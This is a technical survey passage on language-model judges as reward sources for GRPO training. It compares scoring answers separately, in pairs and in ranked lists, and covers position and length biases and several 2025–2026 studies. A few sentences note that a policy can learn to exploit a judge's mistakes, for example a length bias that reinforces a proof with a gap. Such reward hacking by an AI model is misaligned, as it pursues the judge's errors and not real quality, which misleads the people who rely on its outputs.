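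The reference model would have to stay fixed in every run or change on the same schedule in all of them. Clipping, division by length and any positive-likelihood term would also have to be the same in every run. Each combination would need its own learning-rate search, with the same number of trials.

An online run draws new answers on every pass, so its answers are both fresher and more varied than a stored set. The offline runs should also draw new answers on every pass, but from a generator that keeps its starting weights, to separate the effect of freshness from that of variety.

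The experimenter should report accuracy both for equal numbers of sampled answers and for equal GPU-hours, since a pair takes as much compute to sample as the group it came from but less to train on. The experimenter also needs to run several seeds when the online differences are below two points. In the PPO study's mathematics runs with at least 16 answers per update, the standard error over three seeds was 0.1 to 0.4 points, so three to five seeds per combination would probably be enough to detect a difference of one point.

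## Feedback on reasoning that cannot be checked automatically

A program can compare final answers or run tests, but it cannot mark a proof written in prose, a diagnosis argued from a patient's history or an opinion on a contract. People are too slow to mark several answers to every prompt at every training step, so the judge is usually another language model. In their survey of reward models, Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy as a judge is closely related to its reasoning ability, especially in mathematics and coding. A model that could not have written a particular proof is therefore likely to miss a gap in it.

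*Discriminative* judges output only a number, while *generative* judges write an assessment first. When both start from the same model, generative judges are often better at choosing between solutions, but they are slower.

### Three ways to judge eight proofs

Suppose a policy writes eight proofs that a whole number has an odd number of divisors exactly when it is a perfect square. The judge can score each proof separately, compare the proofs in pairs, or read all eight at once and rank them. If each proof is 2,000 tokens long, these methods require the following amounts of compute.

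| Method | Judge calls | Proof tokens read | Proof tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 8 | 16,000 | 2,000 |
| All pairs, one order | 28 | 112,000 | 4,000 |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 224,000 | 4,000 |
| Whole list, once | 1 | 16,000 | 16,000 |

These figures exclude the instructions and the judge's output. Reading the whole list appears to take little compute, but *EvoRS* (2026) names three risks: the long context, the influence of which answers are in the set, and sensitivity to their order.

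A tournament needs fewer comparisons than judging every pair. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to plan journeys, with eight attempts at each request. In the paper's preferred design, the judge first compares one attempt with the other seven to get a rough order. A knockout follows, in which the strongest attempt meets the weakest, the second strongest meets the second weakest, and so on. This takes 14 comparisons, each run with the two attempts in both orders. The trained model beat a set of reference answers 32.5% of the time, compared with 32.9% after training on all 28 pairs and 27.8% with only the seven initial comparisons. With 250 test requests, gaps of two or three points could be due to chance.

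### Turning judgements into rewards

GRPO needs one number for each answer. Scoring each answer separately gives that number directly. When answers are compared in pairs, the reward can be the number of comparisons an answer wins, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose in *RRC*. For a ranked list, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the best answer a reward of 1, the worst 0 and the others evenly spaced values in between.

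If the pair-wise verdicts are consistent, the best of eight proofs wins seven comparisons, the next wins six, and so on down to none for the worst. These win counts are evenly spaced, as list ranks are, so both methods give the same GRPO advantages: +1.53, +1.09, +0.65 and +0.22 for the top four, and the negatives of these values for the bottom four. A judge that reaches the same order from one list as from 28 pairs can produce the same update from the list with much less compute.

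When verdicts are consistent, win counts don't reflect how much better one answer is than another, though Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that they do. The best of eight proofs wins seven times whether it is slightly better than the second or far better. Rankings also don't show whether all the answers are bad. If all eight proofs are equally bad and a judge gives each of them 2 out of 10, GRPO makes no update. A judge that has to rank them will still put one first, and that proof gets an advantage of +1.53.

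Pair-wise verdicts can also form a cycle, in which one proof beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Wang, Zhu and colleagues ask the judge about each pair several times and discard the verdicts with the weakest majorities until no cycle remains. If the votes in the cycle were 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2, they would discard the 3–2 verdict.

A common shortcut is to compare each answer with a single reference answer and use the judge's probability of choosing that answer over the reference as the reward. This works poorly when the judge reasons before it chooses, because the probability is then often close to 0 or 1. Replacing these probabilities with rankings raised the trained policy's score from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test, and from 52.9% to 57.3% on MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The ranking method also makes more calls to the judge,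 which may explain part of the gain.

### Errors that cancel and errors that remain

Suppose a judge's score for answer $i$ is its true quality $q_i$, plus an error $a$ that is the same for every answer to the prompt, plus a bonus of $b$ for each unit of length $\ell_i$. Subtracting the group mean gives

$$r_i - \bar{r} = (q_i - \bar{q}) + b\,(\ell_i - \bar{\ell})$$

The shared error disappears, as it does in the pair-wise loss that Lee, Kim and colleagues studied. The length bonus remains unless all the answers are equally long. A bonus for confident wording also remains unless all the answers are worded equally confidently.

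The table shows the advantages that GRPO would calculate for four of the proofs with each of four judges. Proofs 1 and 2 are complete, Proof 3 is long and has a gap, and Proof 4 is wrong.

| Judge | Proof 1 | Proof 2 | Proof 3 | Proof 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (8, 7, 5, 4) | +1.26 | +0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 |
| Two points too generous (10, 9, 7, 6) | +1.26 | +0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 |
| Four extra points for Proof 3's length (8, 7, 9, 4) | +0.53 | 0 | +1.07 | −1.60 |
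| Same length preference, ranks only | +0.45 | −0.45 | +1.34 | −1.34 |

The generous judge does no harm. The judge that favors longer proofs causes training to reinforce a proof with a gap most strongly. Asking that judge for a ranking is worse here, because Proof 2, which is complete, falls in the lower half and gets a penalty.

Even a shared error cancels only if it doesn't push any score past the end of the scale. A judge that scores three points too high would give both complete proofs the maximum of 10, hiding the difference between them.

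*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) shows that training with a reward model can lengthen or shorten a model's answers. Answers on AlpacaEval averaged 668 tokens before training, 729 after training with a reward model on chat prompts, and 400 after training with one on mathematics prompts. On Arena-Hard, another chat test, correcting for length and formatting lowered the win rates of models trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points but did not change their ranking, so length explains only part of the measured improvement.

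### When the order of presentation changes the verdict

Pair-wise judges often favour an answer because of its position. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave each of four language models 1,200 pairs of summaries, with each pair in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

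In the extreme case, a judge always picks whichever answer appears first. If the eight proofs always appear in the same order, the first proof gets seven wins and the last gets none, whatever their quality. Judging every pair in both orders removes this bias, but each proof then wins seven of its 14 comparisons, so the scores don't separate good proofs from bad ones and GRPO makes no update.

Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, use this inconsistency to defend scoring each image separately. They asked three models that read both pictures and text to compare pairs of images, and between 25.5% and 54.7% of the verdicts changed with the order of the images. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 62% of the time overall. Their figures imply that it was right about 71% of the time on pairs where both orders gave the same winner, and that Qwen3.5-9B, the least consistent model, was right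 only about 53% of the time on such pairs.

When a judge scores each answer separately, the order of the answers cannot affect the scores, but they can still be unstable. Bai and colleagues did not test whether scores change when the judge repeats them. Zhang and colleagues did in *ArenaRL*, and found that repeated scores of the same attempt varied about as much as scores of different attempts. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then turns much of that noise into advantages. Scores can also depend on the order of the marking criteria. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the criteria changed the top-scoring answer in 21% to 38% of cases, even for the judge with the least average bias. The shifts must have differed between answers, because an equal shift in all eight scores would not have changed which answer scored highest.

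### Single-answer judges trained on pairs

Training a judge to give scores usually requires people to score answers, which is harder than choosing the better of two. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) trains the judge on pairs instead, then uses it to score one answer at a time. For each pair, the judge writes several assessments of each answer without seeing the other, and ends each assessment with a score. An assessment earns a reward if it scores the preferred answer above the rejected answer's average, or the rejected answer below the preferred answer's average. The reward is 1.2 if the score is within two points of the other answer's average and 1.4 if the gap is larger.

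Suppose a judge scores the preferred answer 8, 7 and 5 in three assessments, while its scores for the rejected answer average 5. The first assessment receives a reward of 1.4, the second 1.2 and the third 0. GRPO trains the judge on these rewards, so nobody has to define what a score of 7 means.

The judge based on Qwen3-8B picked the better answer in 84.3% of pairs on RewardBench and 78.7% on RM-Bench, two collections of preference pairs. A discriminative model trained on the same data reached 86.3% and 70.3%. Jian and colleagues then showed their judge both answers at once, without further training. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose to 87.0%, and a 14-billion-parameter version improved from 87.2% to 89.7%. Because the judge was the same, these gains of less than three points are a fairly good estimate of what direct comparison adds.

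PaTaRM's separate scores also worked as rewards for reasoning. The table compares them with a rule-based reward in GRPO training on mathematics.

| Policy and test | Before | Rule-based reward | PaTaRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 89.8% | 90.6% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 90.0% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.4% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MATH-500 | 72.2% | 76.4% | 78.0% |

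The differences on MATH-500 are within the sampling error of a 500-problem test, but those on GSM8K are larger. Jian and colleagues suggest that the judge helps by distinguishing partly correct solutions from one another. However, they reported results after only 96 training steps. The judge was also trained partly on pairs of right and wrong mathematical solutions, and pairs this reliable are rarely available for legal arguments.

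Bai and colleagues also train their image judge on pairs and use it on single images. With a Bradley-Terry reward, which keeps rising as the gap between the two scores widens, the judge's scores drifted towards the ends of the scale. Their method stops increasing the reward once the gap reaches a set margin. Ties are the main remaining weakness. Training reduced the share of pairs in which both images got the same score from 40.9% to 12.2% on one test and from 56.6% to 20.7% on another. Their headline accuracy of 67.9% on the second test excludes ties, and counting each tie as half right lowers it to 63.9%.

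### Judges that read the whole group

GRRM is a judge for machine translation that reads up to four translations together, compares them in writing, ranks them and gives each a score for GRPO. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges put pairs of translations in the right order, averaged over six tests. Random scores would put 40.0% of pairs in the right order on average.

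| Judge | Translations scored separately | Translations read together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.2% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.7% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 48.6% | 64.4% |

These gaps of 14 to 16 points are much larger than PaTaRM's, partly because the test counts a tie as an error unless the reference ratings also tie. Judges that score translations separately often give several of them the maximum score. A discriminative model trained on pairs also scored each translation separately, but it still reached 62.1%, close to GRRM's 64.4%.

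The largest gain, from 51.3% to 88.9% for Gemini, came on a test of idioms and slang with only two translations per sentence. This is evidence for comparing answers, but not for or against using longer lists. On the other five tests, Gemini gained an average of 9.2 points.

A language-model judge scored a translation policy trained with GRPO and GRRM 16 points higher, averaged over seven languages, than one given only supervised training. Part of that gain comes from reinforcement learning itself, which a policy trained with separate scores would also get.

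*You Only Judge Once* (2026) uses a judge that takes several answers to a question about an image or video as one input and scores them all in a single pass. GRPO training with this judge was more stable than with one that scored each answer separately, and it produced a policy that gave better open-ended answers.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* tests list-wise feedback on simulated robots. A vision-language model ranked three, four or five images of a robot arm at a time by how close the arm was to finishing its task. The researchers used each ranking either whole, with a Plackett-Luce loss, or split into pairs, with a Bradley-Terry loss. With the best Plackett-Luce setting, the robot completed 86% of its attempts. In each of the three tasks, at least one list length did about as well as the pair-wise methods or better, but picking the best of three lengths after seeing the results favors lists.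 Longer lists contain more comparisons, but they are more likely to include images that the model can hardly tell apart.

### Effects on the trained policy

A more accurate judge does not always produce a better policy. Liu, Xu and colleagues warn that a judge's accuracy on fixed tests may not predict its value in online training, where the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. It is therefore more informative to compare policies whose training differed only in the form of judgement.

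*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for long research reports, with eight reports per question and the same judge throughout. In its tournaments, the judge compares two or four reports at a time and advances half of them to the next round. A report's reward depends on how many rounds it wins over one or more repeats of the tournament. The table gives scores out of 100 on a set of research questions, on which the untrained policy scored 32.1.

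| Reward | After first pass | After second pass |
|---|---|---|
| One score per report | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Scores on several criteria | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Scores on several criteria, normalised separately | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| All pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournaments, average of ten settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournaments, best setting | 52.3 | 55.1 |

After the first pass, comparing reports in pairs did better than every form of scoring them separately. After the second, separate scoring had caught up when each criterion was normalised on its own. The best tournament beat comparing all pairs by 4.5 to 6 points, but the average tournament led by only about one point. Each result comes from a single run, and changing the number of repeats moved the score by as much as ten points with no clear pattern, so the best setting may have been partly lucky. Yang, Chen and colleagues also used the same model to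 judge the reports in training and in the final test, so a policy that had learned to exploit that judge's preferences would have scored well.

The separate-scoring runs took 11.5 hours on average, and the pair-wise run took 88.6. A tournament took 59.7 hours, even though it used only seven judge calls per question and separate scoring needs at least eight. The number of calls is therefore a poor guide to running time, perhaps because each comparison involves at least two long reports and later rounds have to wait for earlier ones.

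*ArenaRL* reports a larger advantage for comparisons. In its main travel-planning test, the policy trained with tournaments won 41.8% of the time, while the one trained with ordinary GRPO, which scores each attempt separately, won 16.4%, no better than before reinforcement learning. But the tournament judge also received each attempt's reasoning and tool use, whereas the judge for ordinary GRPO received only the final answer. This extra information could account for much of the difference.

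### Matching the judgement to the loss

GRPO can use any of these judgements once they are converted into one number per answer, so a group-wise loss does not require a group-wise judge. PaTaRM learns from pairs but scores each answer separately, and the robot experiments use ranked lists to train a reward model that scores one state at a time. The conversion matters because it can discard information in the original judgement or add information that was not there.

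If a judge can reliably order answers but not measure how far apart they are, it suits a loss that uses only the order, such as DPO on pairs or Plackett-Luce on lists. Converting its verdicts into probabilities adds gaps that may mean little. Using ranks in GRPO makes all the gaps equal, which is reasonable if the answers differ steadily in quality but misleading if seven are equally good and one is wrong. There is little reason to collect a full ranking if the trainer plans to keep only the best and worst answers for DPO.

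A ranking of proofs doesn't show whether each proof is valid, which matters most. As with GOPO, a reward based on ranks alone can therefore reinforce an invalid proof. A judge could first mark each proof separately, then compare only those with the same mark. With eight proofs and a three-way tie at the top, marking would take eight calls and comparing the tied proofs in both orders would take six. That makes 14 calls, compared with 56 for comparing all eight proofs with each other in both orders. The comparisons would decide only between proofs that the judge already considers equally sound, so a wrong verdict would do less harm.
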